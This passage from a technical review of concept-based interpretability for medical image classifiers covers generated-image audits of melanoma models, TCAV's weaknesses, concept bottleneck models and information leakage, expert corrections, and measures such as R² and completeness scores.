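At first, about 80% of the generated prototype images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The team traced this to the average values of the starting noise, and adjusting those values reduced the share to between 7% and 13%.

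### Control classifiers with a known target

Nobody knows which signs a melanoma classifier uses, so Rahman and colleagues first tested their audit on control classifiers, each trained to detect a single sign. If the audit works, the knob for that sign should have the largest effect. Before the run, the team wrote the pass criterion into the code, requiring that knob to have the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of the four baselines.

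The control classifier for the blue-whitish veil failed in all four. The team trained it on the quarter of images with the highest veil scores and the quarter with the lowest. But veils are rare. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more, so most images in the "high" group had practically no veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. The classifier had apparently learned these other differences, since the vascular and pigmentation knobs each moved its logit by 4.9, while the veil knob, which was unreliable anyway, moved it by 1.2.

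The team then built matched controls for the four better knobs. Each pair had one image that scored high on the target sign and one that scored low on it, with similar scores on the other six signs and the same melanoma label. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in any other sign. The team trained four classifiers per sign and compared four methods on them. Two were versions of TCAV, the team's own and the one in Captum, a widely available software library. Another fitted the logit linearly to the concept scores of real images, without any intervention.

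| Method | Matched controls whose target it identified | Agreement between retrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images with knobs | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, Captum version | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
| Linear fit on real images | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the average correlation between the concept effects of two classifiers with the same design but different random starts. By this measure, retraining alone changed the TCAV results a great deal.

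In the 16 passes, the same concept model had supplied the labels for both the knobs and the controls, so an error in that model could have made them agree. The team therefore repeated the test with labels from the second concept model, and all 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed. Regression structures had only 37 usable training pairs, fewer than the required 50. The two concept models learned from the same images, so they may still share errors.

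TCAV had passed the faulty veil control. TCAV's example images came from the same veil scores as the control's training labels, so both contained the same mixture of other signs. The linear fit's perfect result is also less impressive than it looks, because such a fit goes wrong when signs occur together, and the matching had largely removed these correlations. On the melanoma classifiers, the linear fit disagreed with the generated images. It ranked vascular structures first and gave regression structures a negative effect, whereas the regression knob raised the logit.

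### Why TCAV scores at the last layer were 0 or 1

Of the scores from the Captum version, 95.8% were exactly 0 or 1. The cause is the design of networks such as ResNet-50, which, as described earlier, average each activation map of the last layer and add up the weighted averages. If *ā*ₖ is the average of map *k*, *w*ₖ its weight and *b* a constant, then:

*l* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ *ā*ₖ

The gradient of *l* with respect to *ā*ₖ is *w*ₖ, so the sensitivity becomes *S* = Σₖ *v*ₖ *w*ₖ, which is the same for every image. Either all melanomas count as positive and the score is 1, or none do and it is 0. Even a score of 1 at this layer means only that the CAV and the weights point in broadly the same direction. This explains only part of TCAV's poor result, since four of the five failures of the team's own version were in ViT-B/16, a network with a different design.

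Counting only signs causes trouble at other layers too. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that for a concept with almost no influence, *S* stays close to zero and small changes in the example images flip its sign. Collecting more examples makes the CAV more stable but not the score. They propose replacing each yes-or-no count with a value between 0 and 1:

contribution of an image = Φ(*S* / τ)

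Here τ is the standard deviation of *S* across redraws of the example images, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image with *S* = 0 contributes 0.5, and one with *S* = 2τ contributes 0.98. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, every image would still contribute the same value, but that value would now reflect the uncertainty in the sign of *S*.

The CAV can also point in the wrong direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes evidence that noise in the activations can turn a linear classifier's weights away from the concept. The pattern-based CAV, an alternative, is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average activation of images without it. Rahman and colleagues did not test either variant, so their results apply only to the TCAV versions and layers they used.

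### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers could not learn what a melanoma looks like, but 13% of the tests on them still showed a positive, significant effect for a knob. Eleven of the 18 responded most strongly to the pigmentation knob, and four of them would have passed the three-out-of-four rule as pigmentation detectors. One reason is that the significance test counts each generated image as separate evidence. Almost any network responds in some way when a picture changes, and with enough images even a trivial response becomes significant.

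The size of the effect was more informative. The team divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images to compare classifiers with different scales. The pigmentation knob's effect averaged 1.01 standard deviations in six melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the 18 classifiers with shuffled labels. The team also measured how far the target's effect exceeded the next largest one. For pigment network and vascular structures, this margin separated the matched controls from all the shuffled-label classifiers. For pigmentation, it separated seven of the eight controls. The margins for regression structures were close to zero, so the 16 passes out of 16 for that sign are much weaker evidence than they appear.

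### What moved the melanoma classifiers

Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main collection, by 3.12 on average. An increase of that size raises a probability from 0.05 to 0.54. The logit also rose in all six classifiers trained on a different collection, by 4.01 on average. This agrees with DeGrave and colleagues' finding that dermatology classifiers respond to darker pigment in the lesion.

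The other knobs gave less consistent results. The regression knob raised the logit by an average of 2.17 in the first six classifiers, but had a clear effect in only one of the six trained on the other collection. The pigment-network knob had almost no effect (+0.05), although an atypical network earns two points on the checklist and irregular blotches only one. Rahman and colleagues do not call this a defect, because no dermatologist checked whether the generated networks look atypical. Their second concept model was also poor at telling atypical from typical networks in images from another centre (AUC 0.58).

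Changing only the target colour also moved the logit. Lowering lightness by 10 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, raised the logit by 0.23 to 0.60. Colour also accounted for part of the pigmentation effect. When the team split that effect, the change in pigmentation contributed between 0.38 and 1.38, depending on the classifier, and the accompanying change in colour contributed between 0.38 and 1.40. Reporting only pigmentation would attribute both contributions to that sign.

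For this split, the team fitted the change in the logit to the measured changes in all seven checklist signs and in average colour, which is not on the checklist. **Together these explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the melanoma classifiers' responses**, leaving 71% to 90% unexplained.

The classifiers do not necessarily rely mostly on unnamed features. The fit assumes that the logit changes in proportion to each sign, but a network may respond to combinations or thresholds. Errors in the concept scores also reduce the share of variation that the fit can explain. Still, a classifier can respond strongly when pigmentation is adjusted, even if the checklist does not explain most of the variation in its responses.

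The study has further limitations, most of which Rahman and colleagues list themselves:

- **Images.** The generator produces images of only 128 by 128 pixels, and the artificial melanoma prototypes look unlike real melanomas. The classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with an AUC of 0.629 to 0.677. The audit therefore measures responses to changes in an image, not diagnostic accuracy.
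- **Labels.** All the concept scores come from models, and both concept models learned from Derm7pt, with the conflicting labels described earlier.
- **Overlap.** The generator's training images included all the melanomas that the team used to test the main classifiers. The classifiers trained on the other collection went through the same generator, so they do not provide a check on the generator itself.
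- **Statistics.** The error margins describe variation between generated images, not between patients. Eighteen shuffled-label classifiers give only a rough idea of what chance can produce.
- **Order of decisions.** The team designed the matched controls after the first control had failed, and did not register any of the rules with an outside body. They chose the analysis behind the 10–29% figure after seeing the main results.

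## Models that must predict through clinical concepts

TCAV and generated images test a finished network, which may reach its diagnosis without using any named concept. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has to compute the diagnosis from concept scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. A developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to hold one number per concept, and adds a training penalty that pushes each number towards the expert's label for that concept. The training images therefore need concept labels as well as diagnoses, which makes them expensive, but new images need neither.

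### Three ways of training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training *g*, which scores the concepts, and *f*, which turns the scores into a diagnosis:

1. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the experts' concept labels, and *f* separately learns to predict the diagnosis from those same labels. Only when the model is in use does *f* receive the scores from *g*.
2. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces. This lets *f* adapt to the typical errors of *g*.
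3. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the program lowers a single total:

loss = diagnosis loss + λ · (sum of the concept losses)

The developer chooses λ. A very large value gives nearly the same result as sequential training, and a value near 0 gives an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not match the clinical concepts they are named after. In joint training the diagnosis loss also changes *g*, so a concept score can move away from its label if this improves the diagnosis.

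The medical test used 36,369 examples from a study of knee osteoarthritis. The models had to predict radiologists' severity grade, here on a scale from 0 to 3, through ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error (root mean square error) was 0.418 grades for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and with about a quarter of the data the sequential model matched the ordinary network trained on all of it.

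Knee grading is an unusually favourable task because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the concept set is close to complete by definition. In a second test, with photographs of 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as wing colour, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the images, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%. The joint model, which could adjust its concept scores to improve the final prediction, misclassified 19.9%.

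A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and another in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the images, and the CBMs misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds and was only weakly associated with any one of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect every concept set to provide this benefit.

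### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that a CBM has scored an image artefact as a bone spur can overwrite that score, and *f* then recomputes the grade. An ordinary network allows no comparable correction, because even if a linear classifier can detect "bone spur" from its activations, nobody knows how to change those activations to remove only that concept.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the radiologists' labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its second part had been trained on such labels. No radiologist worked with the model, so these figures show what perfect corrections could achieve.

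Corrections can also fail. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, entering the true concept values slightly increased the error because the model's scores had drifted so far from the concepts that *f* could no longer use the correct values well.

### What the image holds beyond the concepts

Whether a concept set is complete for a task has a precise definition. Let *X* be the image, *C* the true concept labels and *Y* the diagnosis. The information about the diagnosis that the image holds beyond the concepts is:

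*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

*H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains once the concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known too. If the difference is zero, the set of concepts is complete for the task.

If 100 lesions have identical labels on the 7-point checklist and half are melanomas, the checklist leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each diagnosis. If the images would allow a perfect diagnosis, the concept set is missing that whole bit. Nápoles and colleagues found such ambiguous labels on 30% of the images in Derm7pt, so the concept set there is missing at most about 0.3 bits per image on average.

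If *f* receives only correct yes-or-no concepts, it must give all 100 lesions the same probability, however long the training lasts. The developer can accept the lost accuracy or let more information from the image reach the diagnosis, either through a separate connection or through the concept scores themselves (leakage).

How much accuracy a model loses with a bottleneck depends on the task. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports results from adding one to a strong image network. The AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.918 on breast ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.0%.

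*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) does not depend on any model, so its value does not show whether a particular model uses something that the concept set lacks.

### How a concept score can carry a hidden cue

Suppose that a CBM gives a score between 0 and 1 for "irregular streaks", and that a score above 0.5 counts as "present". All the lesions in question do have irregular streaks. Some also contain a hidden cue that is on no list, such as a slight colour cast from one clinic's camera. The model gives a score of 0.91 when the cue is present and 0.89 when it is absent. Its second part computes the melanoma logit as:

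*l* = 200 × (score − 0.90)

With the colour cast, the logit is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the probability of melanoma is 0.88. Without it, the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The dermatologist reads "irregular streaks: present" in both cases and agrees. The concept is correct and the model does compute the diagnosis from the concept score, but the colour cast determines whether that diagnosis is melanoma.

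Joint training favors this arrangement. Suppose the cue matches the diagnosis in the training data and half of the lesions have it. A model that gives every lesion a concept score of 0.90 can then do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 for each, with a diagnosis loss of 0.69. Splitting the scores into 0.91 and 0.89 according to the cue lowers that loss to 0.13. The average concept loss rises by less than 0.0001, because the slightly better scores almost cancel out the slightly worse ones. With any ordinary λ, the split therefore lowers the total loss.

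The example also shows how a correction can go wrong. If the dermatologist confirms the streaks by setting their score to 1.00, the logit becomes 20 and the probability of melanoma becomes practically 1, with or without the cue. The model was already right about the streaks, but confirming them removes the distinction it used to make the diagnosis.

Independent training doesn't reward *g* for encoding these fine differences, because the diagnosis loss never reaches *g*, and *f* learns from labels that don't contain them. Passing only "present" or "absent" to *f* would also block this path, because a single yes-or-no value can't separate 0.91 from 0.89. A set of several such values could still carry a cue if the model misreports concepts that matter little to the diagnosis. The literature is less clear on whether yes-or-no concepts reduce leakage. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive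 Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that they leak more than graded ones, and cite a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cites the same paper for the finding that graded scores let the second part of the model exploit extra information.

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, because both scores in the example count as correct. Sinha and Zhang describe two experiments on where concept scores come from. In one, heatmaps for individual concepts also covered irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background. In the other, researchers masked the part of the image that contained a concept, and the CBMs still gave values for it. A model can do this by inferring the hidden concept from others that usually occur with it.

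### Measuring leakage

Two measures compare the information in the predicted scores with the information in the true labels. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, take them from work by Parisini and colleagues. Let *c*ᵢ be the true label of concept *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ its predicted score and *y* the diagnosis. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a score holds about the diagnosis:

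CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

In the irregular streaks example, every lesion has the concept, so the true label provides no information about the diagnosis. The predicted score still determines the diagnosis completely, so CTL is 1, the highest possible value.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two scores hold about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ) *H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ) *H*(*c*ⱼ)))

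It rises when, for instance, the score for streaks tracks the score for pigment network more closely than the true labels justify. Both measures need expert labels and detect only information about the diagnosis or other listed concepts. A scanner signature adds to CTL only to the extent that it predicts the diagnosis in the test images.

Narain and colleagues applied the measures to acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, using measurements and written notes, rather than images, from the records of 1,953 intensive-care patients. The basic CBM had 14 concepts, mostly scores for how badly the lungs, heart, kidneys and nervous system were failing. An extended version added eight yes-or-no concepts that a language model extracted from the notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia or heart failure.

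Leakage was low in both versions. When the team added the eight new concepts, average ICL over the 14 original concepts fell from 0.015 to 0.010, while average CTL rose from 0.012 to 0.020. Narain and colleagues regard the two CTL results as similar and conclude that the extended model leaks less. A more cautious reading of the averages is that ICL fell but CTL, which concerns the diagnosis directly, may have grown.

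They also report that the mutual information between predicted and true diagnoses almost tripled, and take this as a further sign of reduced leakage. But mutual information rises whenever predictions become more accurate, and leakage can also improve accuracy.

### Unnamed concepts and side channels

The simplest way to handle an incomplete concept set is to give the model extra unlabeled scores and let it learn what to put in them. The 2024 version of *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* does this by adding as many unnamed concepts as there are diagnoses, with a training penalty that keeps them different from the named concepts and from each other. On Derm7pt, the model reached an AUC of 0.940 for telling melanomas from ordinary moles and outperformed a network without concepts by 1 to 2 percentage points. The test left out all other diagnoses,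 so it did not include pairs such as the melanoma and the seborrheic keratosis with identical concept labels.

The drawback is that the explanation lists "C1" and "C2" with their contributions after the named signs. A dermatologist can see that C1 changed the diagnosis but can't check C1 against the lesion. To test faithfulness, the team set high concept scores to zero, and accuracy collapsed. This confirms that the diagnosis depends on the scores, but a leaky model would give the same result, because setting a score to zero also deletes any other information it carried.

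A side channel is a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis that bypasses the concepts, such as the latent part of the lung-nodule network of Ali and colleagues. It can restore the accuracy of an ordinary network, and it makes the concept scores less likely to carry hidden information. However, Koh and colleagues point out that it prevents clean corrections. If a radiologist changes "spiculated margin" to absent, the side channel may still carry information about the spikes, and the diagnosis may hardly change.

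### Remedies that draw on medical knowledge

Unnamed additions are hard to check, so several groups have tried to take the missing concepts, or rules for using them, from medicine. The version of *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* presented at the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL) in July 2026 searches for its additional concepts in a bank built from the medical literature, so each addition has a medical name and a doctor can look for it in the image. Even with a medical name, a concept's score may not track what the name means. Janizek and colleagues had this problem when their vector for "tattoo" responded to surgical ink.

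In the ARDS study, the basic CBM missed 77 patients with ARDS and raised 46 false alarms. With the eight concepts that a language model drew from the notes, it missed 22 and raised 55. Part of this gain may have come about because a clinician had decided who had ARDS by reading the notes, radiology reports and heart scans, and the language model read the same kinds of documents. One of the eight concepts was whether the text gave an overall impression of ARDS, which comes close to asking for the diagnosis.

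Harmanani and colleagues use clinical guidelines both to train a model and to explain its predictions. During training, a vision-language model writes a report for each image from the concept labels, the diagnosis and a summary of the BI-RADS rules, and the image network learns to match images with these reports. In use, the network predicts the concepts and the probability of cancer, and a language model uses these predictions and the guideline to write a justification. The system reached an AUC of 0.942 on breast ultrasound, slightly above the 0.935 of the plain image network.

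This system is no longer a bottleneck, because it predicts the probability of cancer directly from the image features. The language model is given the result and writes an explanation without access to how the image network computed it. When Harmanani and colleagues added the guideline reports to a real bottleneck, the AUC was 0.920, so the reports recovered very little of the loss.

Their evaluation also shows that a model can give plausible explanations for bad predictions. A radiologist scored the written reasoning on 20 cases for correct and coherent use of the guideline. Qwen2.5VL-7B, a general model that worked directly from the ultrasound images, received 98% to 100% on all three scales. On the larger test set, it found 30% of the cancers and identified none of the benign lesions as benign. Its reasoning applied the guideline fluently, but often to findings that were not in the image.

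In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues changed how much each concept counts while keeping the same set of concepts. A pathologist ranked the importance of 11 concepts for each of five types of white blood cell. For an eosinophil, for example, granule colour matters a great deal and cell shape hardly at all. During training, the team deleted one concept score at a time and penalised the model if deleting an important concept changed the prediction too little, or if deleting an unimportant one changed it too much.

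The method helped most on images from other microscopes and stains. In one design, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 66.3 to 70.5 on one outside collection and from 54.5 to 58.4 on another, though the error margins overlap. Replacing the pathologist's ranking with a random one gave 67.4 and 52.7. The pathologist's knowledge therefore seems to have contributed. On familiar skin images, a few models became very slightly worse. The penalty makes the diagnosis depend on the right scores, but it does not check what those scores contain.

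A much longer list of medical terms does not solve the problem either. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) describes CT scans with 376,194 statements taken from radiology reports and uses those statements to predict 221 diagnoses recorded in patients' health records. One statement about calcium in the aorta and the coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. The statement is a correct radiological finding, but it is a shortcut for predicting depression, and it may be so useful because calcified arteries are common in old age.

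For 86 of the diagnoses, Wu and colleagues then allowed only statements that clinicians had accepted as relevant evidence. The AUC was 0.751, up from 0.741 without the restriction, so restricting the vocabulary need not reduce accuracy. But each statement is a direction in a shared space of activations, whereas a strict CBM would give it a separate score with its own label. The permitted directions may therefore still carry information beyond their names.

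### The dispute over "benign" leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect for three reasons. Correcting a score that carries hidden information may have unpredictable effects. A user who reads the scores can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its diagnosis. And the hidden information may be a shortcut that fails when the images change.

In June 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga argued against this view. Concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A CBM without leakage will therefore be inaccurate, and people who have to choose generally prefer accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it better to control where the extra information goes.

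Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part that holds the concept and a remainder, and two conditions are met. First, the remainders together (*R*) must supply the information about the diagnosis that the concept set lacks, so that *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) is about as large as *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). Second, whatever a concept contributes to the diagnosis must be in the part that holds the concept, which is the part that a correction overwrites.

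To encourage this, the program fills in the true value of every concept during training and adds the resulting diagnosis loss to the total. The second part of the model then always receives correct concepts in the expected place. Storing the same information in the remainder would bring no benefit, so the remainder should come to hold other information. Espinosa Zarlenga offers this last step as a hypothesis about how networks learn, and proves only that the added loss favours the first condition.

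The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, trained with the added loss, had 500 unnamed activations beside the 22 concepts. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and recognised the concepts about as well as the CBM did. It also improved when it received correct concepts.

The model trained with the added loss also appeared to use the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each of the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the added loss, only 2.0 matched.

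These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts still explain the leaky model's predictions. Both models recognise the concepts equally well, so most of the 26-point gain presumably comes from the unnamed activations. The 22 concepts therefore do not explain why the leaky model was right and the other wrong on at least about a quarter of the birds. Hundreds of small weights can determine the result even when five large ones agree.

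Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept set is incomplete, even a CBM without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This is true if explaining a prediction means giving all the medical reasons for the true diagnosis. But the concept scores of a leak-free CBM still account for the answer it gave. If it misses a melanoma because it has no concept for asymmetry, a dermatologist can see that asymmetry played no part in the prediction. With a leaky CBM, the dermatologist could not tell whether asymmetry, a ruler in the image or the camera had changed the prediction.

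The paper acknowledges that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. For medical images, this leaves out much of what is in dispute, because a scanner signature would be part of the remainder. The definition of benign leakage doesn't distinguish a real sign of disease from a shortcut if both predict the diagnosis in the training data.

### Do corrections improve the diagnosis?

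The main practical argument for CBMs, with or without leakage, is that they respond well to correction, but this is harder to measure than it seems. In the ARDS study, Narain and colleagues entered the true values of a few concepts for patients whom the basic CBM had misclassified. This corrected 24 of the 77 missed cases and 40 of the 46 false alarms. They then entered each concept's average over all patients, which requires no knowledge of the individual, and corrected 26 missed cases and 40 false alarms. Almost any large change to the concept values may reverse a wrong prediction, and these counts leave out patients whose correct predictions the same change would have made wrong. In the extended model the true values did matter, at least for false alarms, where they corrected 45 of 55 and the averages corrected only 10.

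Correcting only some of a model's errors can also make a diagnosis worse. Suppose a model misses an irregular margin, which should have added 2 to the logit for cancer, and wrongly reports calcifications, which adds 2. The errors cancel out. If a radiologist removes the calcifications but also misses the margin, the logit falls by 2 and a correct result moves away from cancer.

Some developers therefore train models to keep the harm from corrections low. In November 2026, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examined whether this makes the corrected diagnoses better. For each correction they recorded the change in the diagnosis loss. Harm is the average of all increases, and useful gain the average of all decreases, with unaffected cases counting as zero in both, so that:

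loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

A model that ignores every correction has no harm at all, and no useful gain.

The medical part of the audit used three collections of breast ultrasound images, in which experts had labelled six groups of BI-RADS descriptors. Lai and colleagues compared training that minimised the average loss over an image's possible corrections with training that minimised the loss for the worst correction. To isolate the response to corrections, they applied both models' responses to the same starting prediction. The table gives the results for models trained and tested on images from the same collection.

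| Collection | Reduction in harm | Reduction in useful gain | Change in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital images | 0.008 | 0.017 | +0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | +0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | +0.034 |

Worst-case training reduced harm in every collection, but it reduced the useful gain by about twice as much. The same pattern appeared in all 21 combinations of training and test collections, although these share images and models, so they are not 21 separate confirmations. When the team chose between models by harm alone, they picked the less helpful one on all three collections.

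A model can also look safer because its first predictions are worse. On the bird photographs, Lai and colleagues tested a penalty on harmful corrections that Verghese and colleagues had proposed a month earlier. The penalty reduced harm for all 80 concept sets they tried, but the loss after partial correction was also higher for all 80. Nearly all of that difference was present before any correction. Harm is measured from the model's first prediction, so a poor first prediction leaves less room for a correction to make things worse. The team reproduced the reduction in harm by shrinking the responses to corrections of a model trained without the penalty, typically to about 13% of their size. The model with shrunken responses had a lower loss than the penalised one before, during and after correction.

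The audit compares the models' responses from the same starting prediction, not complete models as a hospital would use them, and one of the BUS-BRA comparisons reversed when both models started from the other prediction. In a separate test on 146 patients, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. A program entered expert labels as the corrections, so the study did not measure how often radiologists would notice a wrong descriptor or have time to change it.

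The models were also poor at recognising the concepts. On BUS-BRA, their predictions for every group of descriptors were less accurate than always guessing the most common value, yet the AUC for cancer was 0.71 to 0.73. These models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, a design that Espinosa Zarlenga says permits leakage. Some of the diagnosis may therefore have come from information that the descriptors do not name, and a radiologist who corrected all six groups would not have changed that information.

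## How much of a model's score clinical terms account for

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's score clinical terms leave unexplained, without looking inside the model. They take the scores for several hundred cases and check how well the clinical terms doctors recorded for those cases predict the scores.

### Variance explained

The usual tool is linear regression. It predicts each score *s*ᵢ as a weighted sum of the clinical terms and chooses the weights that keep the errors small. If *ŝ*ᵢ is the predicted score and *s̄* the average score, then:

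R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *ŝ*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²

The fraction is the share of the variation in the scores that the terms don't predict. R² is 1 when the terms reproduce every score and 0 when they predict the scores no better than the average score does.

R² rises with every added term, even a meaningless one. In a set of 738 patients, 200 columns of random numbers would "explain" about 27% of the variance. Researchers with long lists therefore report an adjusted R², where *n* is the number of cases and *p* the number of terms:

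adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *p* − 1)

For the random columns, this comes to about zero.

### Why R² does not measure what a model uses

Suppose that a melanoma model computes its logit as:

*s* = *a* + 2*u*

Here *a* is how atypical the pigment network looks, which is on the concept set, and *u* is the amount of surgical ink around the lesion, which is not. Both have a variance of 1, and *r* is the correlation between them. A regression of the logit on *a* alone then gives:

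R² = (1 + 2*r*)² / (5 + 4*r*)

| Correlation between network and ink | R² for the pigment network | Weight that the regression gives it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 2.8 |

The model is the same in every row, and only the patients and the surgeons' habits differ. The logit rises by 1 if the pigment network becomes one unit more atypical and the ink stays the same. R² is 20% in a clinic where surgeons mark lesions regardless of the pigment network. It is 57% where they tend to mark lesions with atypical networks, because the pigment network then also predicts the ink. Someone who read the 57% as a measure of how much the model uses the pigment network would attribute the ink's influence to the network.

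The regression can also hide a term's influence. With a correlation of −0.5, the two influences cancel out, and the pigment network seems to play no part in a score that depends on it directly. R² measures how well a doctor who knows the clinical terms could predict the model's score for similar patients, but finding out whether the model uses a term requires changing the feature it names and holding the rest of the image constant.

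### The completeness score

R² also assumes that each term adds to the score in proportion. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure without this assumption. It tests how much of a network's accuracy survives when all information has to pass through the concepts:

1. Split the trained network at one layer. The first part turns an image into activations, and the second part, *h*, turns activations into a prediction.
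2. Represent each concept as a direction in the activations, as TCAV does. For each part of the image, compute how closely the activations match each direction, and set weak matches to zero.
3. Train a small network, *g*, to turn these concept scores back into activations from which *h* can make correct predictions. The network *h* stays as it was.
4. Compare the accuracy of this detour with the accuracy of the original network.

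The completeness score η is:

η = (accuracy through the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

If a network classifies 90% of images correctly, classification through the concepts gets 70% and guessing gets 50%, then η = (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. Keeping *H* fixed ties the result to the network under study and reduces the computation needed, since only *g* has to be trained. Training *g* still takes time, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out, and a poorly trained *g* makes the concepts look less complete than they are.

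Yeh and colleagues illustrate the measure with a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. Each concept is present in half of the cases, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the concepts can predict every answer, but with one missing they can only guess, so η falls from 1 to 0. A completeness score of 0 can therefore mean that only one concept is missing from the list. A linear regression would give an R² of 0 even with the full list, because no concept on its own makes "yes" more or less likely.

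Completeness has the same weakness as R² when features occur together. Suppose a model responds only to surgical ink, and surgeons mark nearly every lesion that has an atypical pigment network. Then *g* can learn to map "atypical network" to the activations that ink normally produces, and *h* will output "melanoma". The completeness score will be close to 1 even though the model never used the pigment network.

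A complete set of concepts can also contain shortcuts. Yeh and colleagues wrote a program that searches for concepts with a high combined completeness score, and applied it to photographs of 50 kinds of animals. One concept it found was grass texture, which mattered for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. They add that a high score from concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network relies on things that are hard to explain.

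### A survival model for colorectal cancer

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) provides a well-documented measurement of how much of a model's score clinical terms leave unexplained. The model uses tissue slides to estimate how likely a patient is to die of colorectal cancer. It covers stage II cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes, and stage III, which has. Such an estimate could help doctors find the minority of stage II patients who benefit from chemotherapy after surgery.

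All the slides came from the archive of the Medical University of Graz. The team developed the model on 3,652 cases and tested it on two further sets. Validation set 1 had 1,239 cases from the same years as the development cases (1984 to 2007), and validation set 2 had 738 cases from 2008 to 2013.

One network finds the tumour on each slide. A second network extracts features from square patches of the tumour region, each about half a millimetre wide, then averages those features and computes a risk score for the patient. The second network learned from survival times alone, without labels for glands, grades or invaded veins.

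The score predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.698 in set 1 and 0.686 in set 2. Survival differed considerably by score even among patients at the same stage. In stage III, 76% of the low-risk group in set 1 survived the cancer for five years, compared with 41% of the high-risk group. Adding the score to the patient's details and the pathologist's findings raised the AUC by 0.055 in set 1 and 0.038 in set 2, to 0.733 and 0.721, so the score held information about the disease that those records lacked.

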